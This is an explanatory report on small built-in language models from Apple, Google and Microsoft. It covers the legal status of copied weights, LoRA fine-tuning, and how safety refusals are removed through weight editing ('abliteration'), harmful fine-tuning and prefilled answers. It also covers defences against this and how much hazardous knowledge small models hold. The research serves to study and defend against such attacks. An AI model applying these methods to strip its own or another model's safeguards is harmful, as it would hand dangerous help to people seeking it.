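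The legal notice for fm forbids using Apple's models from a program "except as expressly permitted", yet fm includes a server whose only purpose is to take requests from programs. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asked Apple whether an app sold or given to other people may rely on that server. The answer isn't clear from the notice. apfel calls the framework directly, so the question doesn't affect it.

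Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy the model, change it, build it into products and sell them. They must pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and neither does the MIT licence that covers Microsoft's Aion Instruct. Google and Microsoft haven't published the weights of Gemini Nano or Phi Silica under any such licence, so someone who copies those weights can't claim the same permission.

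A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads an extracted model from a stranger may never have accepted the vendor's terms, so the vendor would have to rely on some other right, most obviously copyright. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. Copyright generally protects what people create, but an automatic process sets the weights, adjusting billions of them to improve the model's predictions. A vendor could reply that the weights result from its engineers' choices in designing the model, selecting the training text and deciding what counted as a good answer. The case for copyright in the program code around the model is much stronger, because people wrote at least part of it.

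The uncertainty also affects open models. The Apache licence grants permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If weights aren't protected, Google couldn't use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions on Gemma's weights, but this would matter little to users who were already allowed to copy the model. The lack of copyright protection would matter more to Apple, whose main claim against a stranger with a copy of its weights might then rest on trade secrecy, which is hard to defend once the file is on a public website.

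## Fine-tuning a built-in model cheaply

Someone who wants a built-in model to write quiz questions or follow a house style can give it longer instructions or *fine-tune* it. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on examples of requests with good answers, adjusting its weights to make such answers more likely. Vendors fine-tune their own models, and Apple and Microsoft have both let outside developers do so. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also try it without the vendor's help.

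Changing every weight takes far more memory than running the model. The usual training method stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the latest correction to it, and two running averages of past corrections. At 4 bytes per number, training a model with 3 billion parameters takes 48 gigabytes before processing any text. It also produces a second full-size model.

### Low-rank adaptation

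Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. A layer of a language model normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)\,x.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

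Take a matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, a realistic size for a model of about 3 billion parameters. It holds 9,437,184 weights. The 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes adapters of rank 16, and at that rank the number of trainable parameters is

$$r(d + k) = 16 \times (3{,}072 + 3{,}072) = 98{,}304,$$

or about 1 percent of the original. Doubling the rank would double the count.

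The saving limits training to fairly simple changes to the matrix, because every row of $BA$ is a mixture of the same 16 rows of $A$. Hu and colleagues suspected that most tasks need no more than that. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model for classifying and comparing texts, they trained 4.7 million parameters and averaged 91.3 on eight tests, compared with 91.1 when all the parameters were trained. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the trained addition took up 35 megabytes. These were mostly narrow tasks, so the results don't show that such a small addition could teach a model an unfamiliar field.

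For a 3-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights take 12 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and training 60 million extra parameters adds about 1 gigabyte. Processing the text also takes memory, but the total can fit on a good laptop.

### Apple's toolkit

In 2025 Apple gave outside developers a toolkit for training such adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes its contents as training code and "model assets", which are files of the on-device model in a form the code can use. Any member of Apple's developer programme could download the toolkit after accepting its terms.

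Apple estimated that a basic task would take 100 to 1,000 training examples and a complex one 5,000 or more. For training, it specified a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or a Linux machine with a GPU. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes, and Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server so that users downloaded only the one compatible with their device.

The hardware requirement was not strict. *Training Custom Adapters*, a developer's guide to the toolkit, describes a run on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. The training data was fewer than 100 short plays for children, with special tags marking the characters, dialogue and stage directions. Two passes through the examples took about 70 minutes, and the laptop ran short of memory and got very hot. A faster laptop with 32 gigabytes took about 23 minutes. When asked for a play about a friendly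 robot, the model wrote an ordinary screenplay before training and used the tags afterwards.

The guide also gives the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example answers. The loss on the training examples fell from 0.751 to 0.283 between the first and second passes. The loss on examples held back for testing fell only from 0.604 to 0.571, and on the faster laptop this test loss did not fall. The model had probably learned the format during the first pass and spent much of the second memorising the plays. A few dozen examples were enough to teach it a layout, but this run is no evidence that they could make it an expert in a subject.

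Apple's model took up 13 gigabytes of memory in this run. As with the enlarged copies of Gemini Nano, that size doesn't show that the weights were the unrounded originals.

The toolkit could also run the model in ordinary Python software, outside the framework that apps use. Apple's list of the toolkit's contents doesn't include the guardrail models that check requests and answers in the operating system. Developers who wanted to study the 2025 model's weights therefore had little reason to extract them from a device, though Apple's terms still limited what they could do with the weights.

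Apple kept more control over distribution. Developers could train and test adapters freely, but they needed an entitlement, a permission from Apple, to ship one in an app. Apple's framework would load each adapter only with the model version it was trained for, so developers had to download a new toolkit and retrain whenever Apple changed the model. Apple recommended trying better instructions before training an adapter. It also told developers to test every adapter for safety, which matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

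Apple stopped supporting adapters with its 2026 operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone whose apps relied on adapters asked when a version for the new model would appear. Someone evidently on Apple's staff replied, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", without giving a reason. This may have been partly because of the work of supporting adapters each time the model changed, as it did in 2026.

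### Adapters for Gemini Nano and Phi Silica

Google trains adapters for Chrome's own functions, and Chrome's documentation describes no way for a website to supply one. Chrome checks for new adapters every day. Google can improve an adapter without replacing the base model, but every new version of the base model requires a new set of adapters.

Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini Nano to produce four kinds of summary. Google then used software to check whether each summary followed the requested format, such as staying within a bullet-point limit.

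| Kind of summary | Format errors on articles, before and after | Format errors on chat logs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 13.5% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 0.2% |
| Very short summary | 41.1% → 4.6% | 22.9% → 0.2% |
| Key points | 12.6% → 6.4% | 4.4% → 0.1% |
| Teaser | 51.2% → 6.7% | 29.6% → 3.5% |

Without the adapter, about half of the teasers for articles broke the format rules. Google also had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, compare the summaries for accuracy, coverage and clarity, and it generally preferred those made with the adapter. The format results are stronger evidence because a program can check them exactly, while a language model's preferences are harder to interpret.

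Microsoft, like Apple, lets developers train their own adapters. Its *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* recommends training on at least a few thousand examples. Training runs in Microsoft's cloud, usually for 45 to 60 minutes, and the developer downloads the finished adapter. Unlike with Apple's model, developers therefore don't need a trainable copy of Phi Silica on their own machines. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* lists the feature under an experimental release of the company's development kit.

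The best-documented example is Microsoft's own fine-tuning of Phi Silica to write multiple-choice questions for Kahoot!, a classroom quiz service (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft used GPT-4o, a much larger model, to write about 13,000 example questions from teaching materials. It used 10,000 of them to train an adapter with about 1 percent as many parameters as Phi Silica, and kept the rest for testing. After training, automatic checks, such as limits on answer length, rejected 75 percent fewer questions.

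The evidence on quality is less clear. A panel of AI judges preferred the adapted model's question in 22.5 percent of cases and the original model's in 14.5 percent, while the other 63 percent had no winner. Microsoft also reports a "4.6X uplift" from human graders' comparisons of 2,350 pairs, but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. The adapter didn't fully learn the required data format, so Microsoft had to restate it in the instructions.

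Microsoft trained this adapter against the quantised version of Phi Silica, so a model with heavily rounded weights can still learn a new task. But the adapter works only with Phi Silica, which Microsoft is replacing with Aion Instruct. Developers will have to train a new adapter for that model, as developers using Apple's model had to after each update.

### Why an extracted copy is harder to tune

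Rounding interferes most with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves. In the earlier 2-bit example, the permitted values were −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If training moves a weight from 0.2 to 0.203, rounding returns it to 0.2. The weight has to pass 0.4 before it rounds to 0.6 instead, so rounding can erase thousands of small corrections.

LoRA largely avoids this problem because $W$ stays rounded while $A$ and $B$ keep their full precision. With an ordinary model, people often add $BA$ into $W$ permanently so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. But rounding the sum back to 2 bits may erase much of the training, so the tuner of a built-in model has to either keep the adapter separate or store the sum at higher precision, which makes the file much larger.

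Someone who copied only the main weights of Apple's model would have a worse model than the one on the phone, because a separate adapter repairs some of the rounding damage. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple trained this adapter on the same mix of data as the model itself. An outsider would have to find it too or train a substitute on other data. In the 2024 generation, the adapters for individual features also started from the repair adapter. Apple found training at 2 bits unusually sensitive to its settings, and an outsider would not have the original model for comparison, as Apple's engineers did. There seems to be no published measurement of how well an outsider could tune a 2-bit copy.

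An extracted copy may also lack its configuration, the file that specifies how many layers the model has, how its matrices fit together and how it tracks word order. lunahr's *gemini-nano-pytorch*, a copy of Gemini Nano for the common training program PyTorch, has a configuration of only 208 bytes, about two lines of text. A skilled person can infer much of a model's design from the sizes of its matrices, but not some settings, such as the exact formula for word positions.

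Software that runs a model on a phone usually can't train it, because the software can read the weights but not change them. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on phone models that first had to rebuild each one in a form that allowed changes. Agyemang and colleagues had to write a three-stage program to convert Apple's small system models, because Apple hasn't documented its compiled format. Even then, a few models crashed the software or failed during prediction. Apple had marked eleven of these models as updatable, meaning it had prepared them for retraining on the device.

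Published models can also be hard to convert and fine-tune. ndurner, in *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, quotes a warning that some widely used conversions of Gemma 4 produced garbage because they rounded an unusual part of the model that should have stayed precise. *Writing a fine-tuning and deployment pipeline isn't as easy as it looks*, a vendor's blog post, describes a standard LoRA program that crashed on one of Gemma 4's layers before training began. Engineers could trace both faults because Google had published the weights and the design. With an extracted model, bad answers might come from the conversion, the rounding, a missing setting or the training examples, and the person fine-tuning it has no reliable original to check against.

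An extracted copy also comes without a training recipe. Microsoft tried various settings for its quiz adapter and found none better than its defaults, while extreme settings prevented the model from learning. Apple's toolkit included working code and examples. An outsider has to find usable settings by trial and error and work out how the vendor marked the start and end of each message during training, because a model tuned with the wrong markers may answer poorly.

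Little of this needs much computing power. Once the copy works, a training run may take an hour on a laptop or a rented graphics chip, as it does for a published model. Most of the effort goes into converting the model into a working copy, which could take someone who understands how these models are built days or weeks, with no guarantee of success. If that person posts a correct conversion online, later users don't have to repeat the work. But a new version of the built-in model may need a new conversion, and it will certainly need a new adapter.

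### The record so far

There is no well-documented public case of anyone fine-tuning an extracted copy of Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or Apple's language model, although the PyTorch copy of Gemini Nano is in a format suited to training. Another Hugging Face user, wave-on-discord, posted a 119-megabyte adapter around mid-2024 under the name *gemini-nano-adapter*. It appears to be one that Google trained and Chrome downloaded, so it shows only that people copied adapters as well as models.

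Huang and colleagues describe an attack that rebuilt models and then planted hidden faults in them by calculating new weights directly, without training. This is evidence that people can change a model taken from a phone, but not that they can teach it a useful new skill.

The people who copied Gemini Nano posted its weights openly on a website where hobbyists commonly share fine-tuned models. If a tuned version had turned out to be especially good at something, somebody would probably have shared it during the past two years, though someone may have tuned an extracted model privately.

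The most likely explanation is that the open-weight sibling is easier to tune and about as good. It comes with a full configuration, a licence that permits changes and, often, instructions from the vendor. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* shows developers how to train a small published model on phone commands and run the result on an Android phone. Developers can also tune the sibling's published weights before rounding them for a phone.

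Developers who want a tuned model don't need to extract Apple's, even though it has no open-weight sibling. For the 2025 model, the toolkit let them train adapters. They have no such toolkit for the 2026 model, but Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* announces that the Foundation Models framework now accepts other models that follow its rules. A developer who has lost an adapter can therefore tune a published model and call it through the same framework.

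## Removing a small model's refusals

Fine-tuning can change whether a model answers a request, as well as how it writes. *Refusal removal* is any change to a model's weights that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. People have shared many altered copies of open models online, usually labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Because the change is in the weights, it affects every request and is included when someone downloads the copy.

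### Why an answer may be missing

A vendor might not want its built-in model to spoil detective novels. If it trained the model to refuse when a reader asks who the murderer is in a particular book, the weights may still contain the name, and removing the refusals could make the model reveal it.

The reader might also get the name by claiming to be the book's editor. Tricking the model with a prompt like this is often called a jailbreak. It doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse the next reader who asks plainly.

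Perhaps the model named the murderer, but a content filter deleted the answer before it reached the screen. Removing the model's refusals would make no difference, because the filter would still delete the answer. The reader would have to run the weights in software without a filter.

Or the model may lack the answer because the novel came out after its training or is too obscure for a model with 3 billion parameters to retain. With its refusals removed, the model would probably name a character anyway, and could easily pick the wrong one. Somebody would have to supply the missing information, for instance by pasting the last chapter into the prompt.

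Experiments also find that an edited model can answer more unsafe requests without answering them much better. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a test in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Why refusals are fragile

A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes whether the model answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and compliance separately in Meta's Llama 3 models. The original models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests about biology, while copies without refusals answered up to 95 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology hardly changed,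 so the original models already had the knowledge they were refusing to share.

In 2023, researchers showed that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could undo its refusal training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. Low-rank adaptation made the process cheap, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends on a narrow part of their internal activity.

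As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across that list, and its strength can be expressed as a single number. In the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, one such pattern was stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The models refused harmless requests when the researchers added the pattern and answered harmful ones when they suppressed it, so the pattern evidently helps cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

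*Direct editing*, which hobbyists call abliteration, changes the weights so that the model produces much less of this pattern. It requires no further training, and most of the model's other behaviour can survive because the edit is narrow. Young also cites an estimate that about 3 percent of a model's weights are critical to safety.

Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. Some have found several directions that affect it, though a later study found that using different directions changed the model's behaviour in nearly the same way. There is also evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An edited model may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally and answer both.

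Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer begins. Someone who runs a model in their own software can write the first few words of its answer, and the model may then continue with an answer it would otherwise have refused to give. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that this worked better on small models. It raised the share of harmful requests answered from 16 to 37 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 13 to 20 percent for one with 8 billion. Unlike refusal removal, this method leaves the weights unchanged, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can do both.

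### What removal does to answer quality

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, compared direct editing with fine-tuning on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families. In some runs they fine-tuned on harmful requests with full answers, as someone trying to remove the refusals would. In others they used only safe answers, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens refusals while training a model for another purpose. A developer who trains an adapter to write quiz questions could weaken refusals in the same way.

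They then asked each altered model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model grade the answers. The fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, whether the training examples were harmful or harmless. Scores dropped more for small models than for large ones. The directly edited copies scored about the same as the originals.

One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on a small set of examples changes the style and length of every answer, while direct editing targets one pattern. The loss probably depends on the examples, so a larger and better set might reduce it.

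Trivia tests are also fairly insensitive to slight damage, since a slightly damaged model can still recall a name. School mathematics is a more sensitive test because one wrong step spoils the result. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured it on a few directly edited models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Changes in score ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the editing method. The gain is about the size of the measurement error, but the loss was more than a quarter of the original score. Direct editing can therefore leave a model's mathematical ability almost intact, but it doesn't do so reliably.

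### Whether newer models are harder to edit

The developer of one editing method reported that older methods increasingly fail on new models. Young tested this claim in 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited all ten models by several methods, with the same limits on effort and side effects. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. He chose the edits using requests from a separate dataset, but that dataset contains 36 of the 972 test requests word for word and another 8 in nearly the same words.

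The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The last column averages this difference across the methods that target one or a few directions.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
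| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

The change in remaining refusals ranged from −1 to +37 points, and only the OLMo pair clearly supports the developer's claim. In the Mistral pair, the newer model initially refused far more often than the older one, but after the removal it refused no more often.

The last pair is the closest in size to the built-in models. On average, editing reduced refusals by about 47 points in the older model and 46 in the newer one, so the newer model was hardly any harder to edit. The newer model refused 17.3 points more than the older one after editing, but it had already refused 16.4 points more before editing. It is also the smaller of the two, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of age from that of size.

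These results depend a good deal on chance because each edit comes from a partly random search. When Young repeated the searches for the small pair, the share of requests that a model still refused typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and once by 25. After edits with a method that adjusts the weights more broadly, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's in the first run but no higher in the second. Young ran the larger pairs only once, so the smaller differences among them could easily be due to chance.

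A failed edit is also weak evidence that a model is robust. One method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90 percent of the requests, about as many as before, while another left it refusing fewer than 1 percent. A publicly posted copy of the newer large Qwen model refused 1.4 percent, compared with 14 percent for Young's best version. His figures reflect a limited effort, since a direction-based search on one of the large models took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre chip.

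### Defences in the weights

A developer who expects people to copy or download a model can't rely on a filter, but can try to train refusals that are harder to remove. Kuo and colleagues examined two defences against harmful fine-tuning. *Tamper-resistant training* simulates fine-tuning attacks so that the refusals survive them. *Self-destructing training* sets the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general abilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama models answered after direct editing, which neither defence was designed to stop.

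| Defence | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 68 | 59 | 85 |
| Self-destructing training | 38 | 41 | 73 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 16 | 22 | 26 |

These figures are higher than a single edited model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues made dozens of edited versions and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used only one version, chosen by testing on other requests, the 8-billion model answered 58 percent under self-destructing training and 6 percent under tamper-resistant training. Tamper-resistant training therefore gave substantial protection, but it lowered the 8-billion model's score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, from 68 to 47, a loss few vendors would accept in a model they ship.

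Kuo and colleagues then proposed a defence against direct editing. During training, software repeatedly simulates an edit and adjusts the weights so that the edited model is less likely to give harmful answers. On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this cut the success rate of direct editing from 93 to 49 percent, but it also made the model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. When the attacker also supplied the first words of the answer, direct editing still succeeded 67 percent of the time despite the defence. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77 percent of the time with or without the defence.

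Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to hide the direction that an editor looks for. An editor can find it because harmful and harmless requests produce different amounts of the pattern. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, measured how far apart the two groups are:

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's average amount of the pattern and $v$ is its variance, which measures how much individual requests differ from that average. Suppose harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones 2, and both variances are 1. Then $d = 16/2 = 8$. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8, $d$ falls to 0.08 and the groups almost completely overlap. Dividing by the variances prevents training from lowering $d$ just by shrinking all the numbers. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing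 harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so refusal has to depend on something other than the pattern.

The researchers tested seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, their defence reduced the harm score under the most damaging attack from 0.85 to 0.17 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without lowering the model's MMLU score. When the researchers accounted for answer quality, their defence had the best average result on each of the eight models.

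That adjustment matters because a broken model can look safe. Another defence reduced the harm score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.003, but the model then refused 86 percent of harmless requests. Other defences led to gibberish or evasive replies, which would count as successes in a test that counts only harmful answers.

Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who redesigns the edit for the defended model. Both omissions are serious for weights that people can download or copy, because anyone who has the weights can keep trying new attacks indefinitely. An earlier defence trains a model to withstand suppression of the refusal pattern. According to Young, it cut one attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent. But when Brugere and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the most damaging attack scored 0.85, the same as with no defence. They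 used the defence's published settings, which may not suit that model.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model so that, if its refusals are removed, most of its answers to dangerous requests are false. This could waste an attacker's time, but it protects less well against someone who can check the answers elsewhere. The paper also suggests that attempts to preserve refusals are unlikely to work, citing evidence that fine-tuning that keeps a model's other abilities intact defeats tamper-resistant defences as a class.

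### Built-in models and their published siblings

People have removed the refusals of open-weight models related to those shipped in phones and browsers, including Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. There is no well-documented public case of anyone doing this to an extracted copy of Gemini Nano. The extraction of Apple's language model and Phi Silica is itself undocumented.

The most detailed evidence on a sibling model comes from *Gemma 4 E4B*, in which the practitioner DreamFast tested 23 altered copies that were already public. DreamFast gave 400 harmful requests to each copy and to the original model. The original answered 31 percent of them, mostly because it answered all 100 requests that concerned copyrighted text. It answered only 23 of the other 300, or about 8 percent.

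Nineteen of the copies had been directly edited in some way, and they answered between 58 and 100 percent of the requests. Fourteen of these 19 did at least as well as the original on school mathematics. The other five scored 7 to 27 points lower, partly because some no longer answered in the required format. Labels were a poor guide to refusals, since one copy with a supposedly uncensored lineage refused exactly as often as the original.

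Featherless (2026), a model-hosting company, lists an altered copy of the smaller E2B that refuses 3 percent of requests, compared with 97 percent for the original. The listing doesn't describe the test, so the figures aren't comparable with DreamFast's.

These results are most likely to carry over to Gemini Nano 4, whose two versions are based on E2B and E4B. If Google mainly changed the models' speed and battery use, their refusals probably depend on much the same internal pattern as Gemma's, but they may not if it added more safety training. Nobody appears to have published a comparison, and Young's results show that models in one family can respond quite differently to the same edit, so a guess could be wrong.

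The case is weaker for older versions of Nano, which are less closely related to any published model, and for Apple's model, which has no closely related published model. Tests on other small models suggest that these models' refusals are probably easy to remove too, but the tests can't show how many refusals would remain after an edit or how much quality the model would lose.

It is also uncertain how well these edits work on heavily quantised models. The models that Young edited and the copies that DreamFast tested had 16-bit weights, while built-in models on phones have as few as 2 bits per weight. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can test a quantised model but can't remove its refusals. A small edit can vanish when software rounds the weights again, just as a small correction from fine-tuning can. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) gives an example from a much larger model, with 74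 billion parameters. In most of the edited matrices, 92 to 100 percent of the intended change survived, but only about half survived in 28 others, which the model stores at 4 bits.

Rounding makes refusal removal harder but doesn't reliably prevent it, because someone with an extracted copy can store the edited weights at higher precision in a larger file. They would first need a working conversion of the model, which the published Gemma models already provide.

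## How much dangerous knowledge a small model holds

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer dangerous questions, but the answers may be wrong. A person who means harm gains something only when the model both answers and answers correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two in one estimate, which they call a model's *effective dangerous capability*:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

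Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a test of hazardous knowledge. Compliance is the share of harmful requests it answers. A model scores 0 if it refuses every request, however much it knows, or if it answers every request wrongly.

### How the estimate works

A direct test of dangerous knowledge would compare a model's replies to realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they used one set of questions to measure accuracy and another to measure compliance.

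The accuracy test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test background knowledge that also has dangerous uses. The toolkit compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, a tendency to refuse doesn't hide its knowledge.

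The compliance test used 1,111 harmful requests in the same three subjects, written by another language model. An automatic judge decided whether each reply complied. The requests have no answer key, so this half of the estimate doesn't measure whether the advice in the replies was correct.

The table gives the biology results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The accuracy figures are for the fine-tuned models.

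| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, before → after | Estimate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
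| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.78 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 |

The Llama model with 3 billion parameters is about the size of a built-in model. Its estimate after fine-tuning is 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47. The same calculation for the largest Llama model gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which is 45 percent higher for a model with 135 times as many parameters.

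Some of that difference comes from compliance rather than knowledge. If both models had complied equally often, the large one's estimate would have been only 27 percent higher. Compliance also depends on how well someone removes the refusals. Direct editing raised the 3-billion-parameter model's compliance to 0.85 and its estimate to 0.56. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's estimate to 0.73, above that of the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model. A directly edited version of the largest model would probably have scored higher than both.

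Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the estimates before and after removal the *safety gap*, and conclude that it widens as models grow. For Qwen, this is largely because the small models rarely refused even before removal. As Alibaba released it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered three quarters of the harmful biology requests, so removing its refusals added almost nothing to the estimate. Fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's estimate by reducing both its accuracy and its compliance.

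### What the estimate leaves out

Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random and always complies scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. That is more than the smallest Qwen model scored after fine-tuning. A standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. If $a$ is the measured accuracy, the share of answers it knows is

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

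In biology, $k$ is 0.56 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.80 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by compliance as before gives corrected estimates of 0.39 and 0.64. The next table shows the same correction for all three subjects.

| Subject | Estimate, 3B | Estimate, 405B | Small model's share of the large one's estimate | The same share, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
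| Biology | 0.47 | 0.68 | 69% | 61% |
| Chemistry | 0.29 | 0.64 | 46% | 31% |
| Computer security | 0.20 | 0.54 | 36% | 22% |

The small model did best in biology, the subject of the paper's main results. In computer security it got 39 percent of the questions right, only 14 points better than guessing. Its estimate there is also low partly because the fine-tuned copy answered only half of the harmful requests on that subject.

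A more basic problem remains after the correction, because a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options. Someone asking a model for help has no list of four options and usually needs several correct answers in a row. If a project depends on ten separate facts and errors are independent, a model that gets each fact right 67 percent of the time will get all ten right about 2 percent of the time, while a model with 85 percent accuracy will do so about 20 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors aren't independent and a careful person can check some answers elsewhere, but they show how a modest difference on a test could become a large one in practice.

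The estimate also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones in WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is too high if the model does worse on the dangerous ones. Their results suggest that WMDP misses some kinds of damage, since fine-tuning cut the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's trivia score from 0.89 to 0.74 but changed its WMDP accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any subject.

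WMDP may be too easy to separate the best models from one another. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85 percent in biology in 2024. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports 86.4 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b, two newer open models. Scores this close suggest that the best models are near the test's ceiling, perhaps because some of the remaining questions are ambiguous. If so, a small model's score of 67 percent understates how far it trails the best models.

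Laboratory work also takes practice, equipment and materials, as well as knowledge of the facts. For biological weapons, the main question is whether a model helps an inexperienced person get further than they otherwise would. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out such help. Those models were among the most capable available, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for a phone-sized model.

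### Willing but unable

The toolkit measures willingness and ability with different questions. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same task in *Willing but Unable*. They gave three Qwen coding models secure programs and asked for versions containing one well-known security flaw. Researchers need such examples to train software that detects flaws. The models often refused, so Carleo and colleagues also tested copies without refusals.

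| Model | Requests refused by the original | Success after refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The smallest model rarely refused even before it was edited, so removing its refusals could add almost nothing, and it still failed more than half of the time. When it failed, it mostly wrote working programs without the requested flaw. Over 93 percent of the code from the edited models was valid. All three models ran with 4-bit weights on an ordinary laptop, which is fairly close to how a model built into a phone or browser runs.

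This result covers one flaw, one programming language and one family of models, so the jump in ability between 3 and 7 billion parameters may occur at a different model size for other tasks. The task tested is also much easier than finding an unknown flaw in someone else's software.

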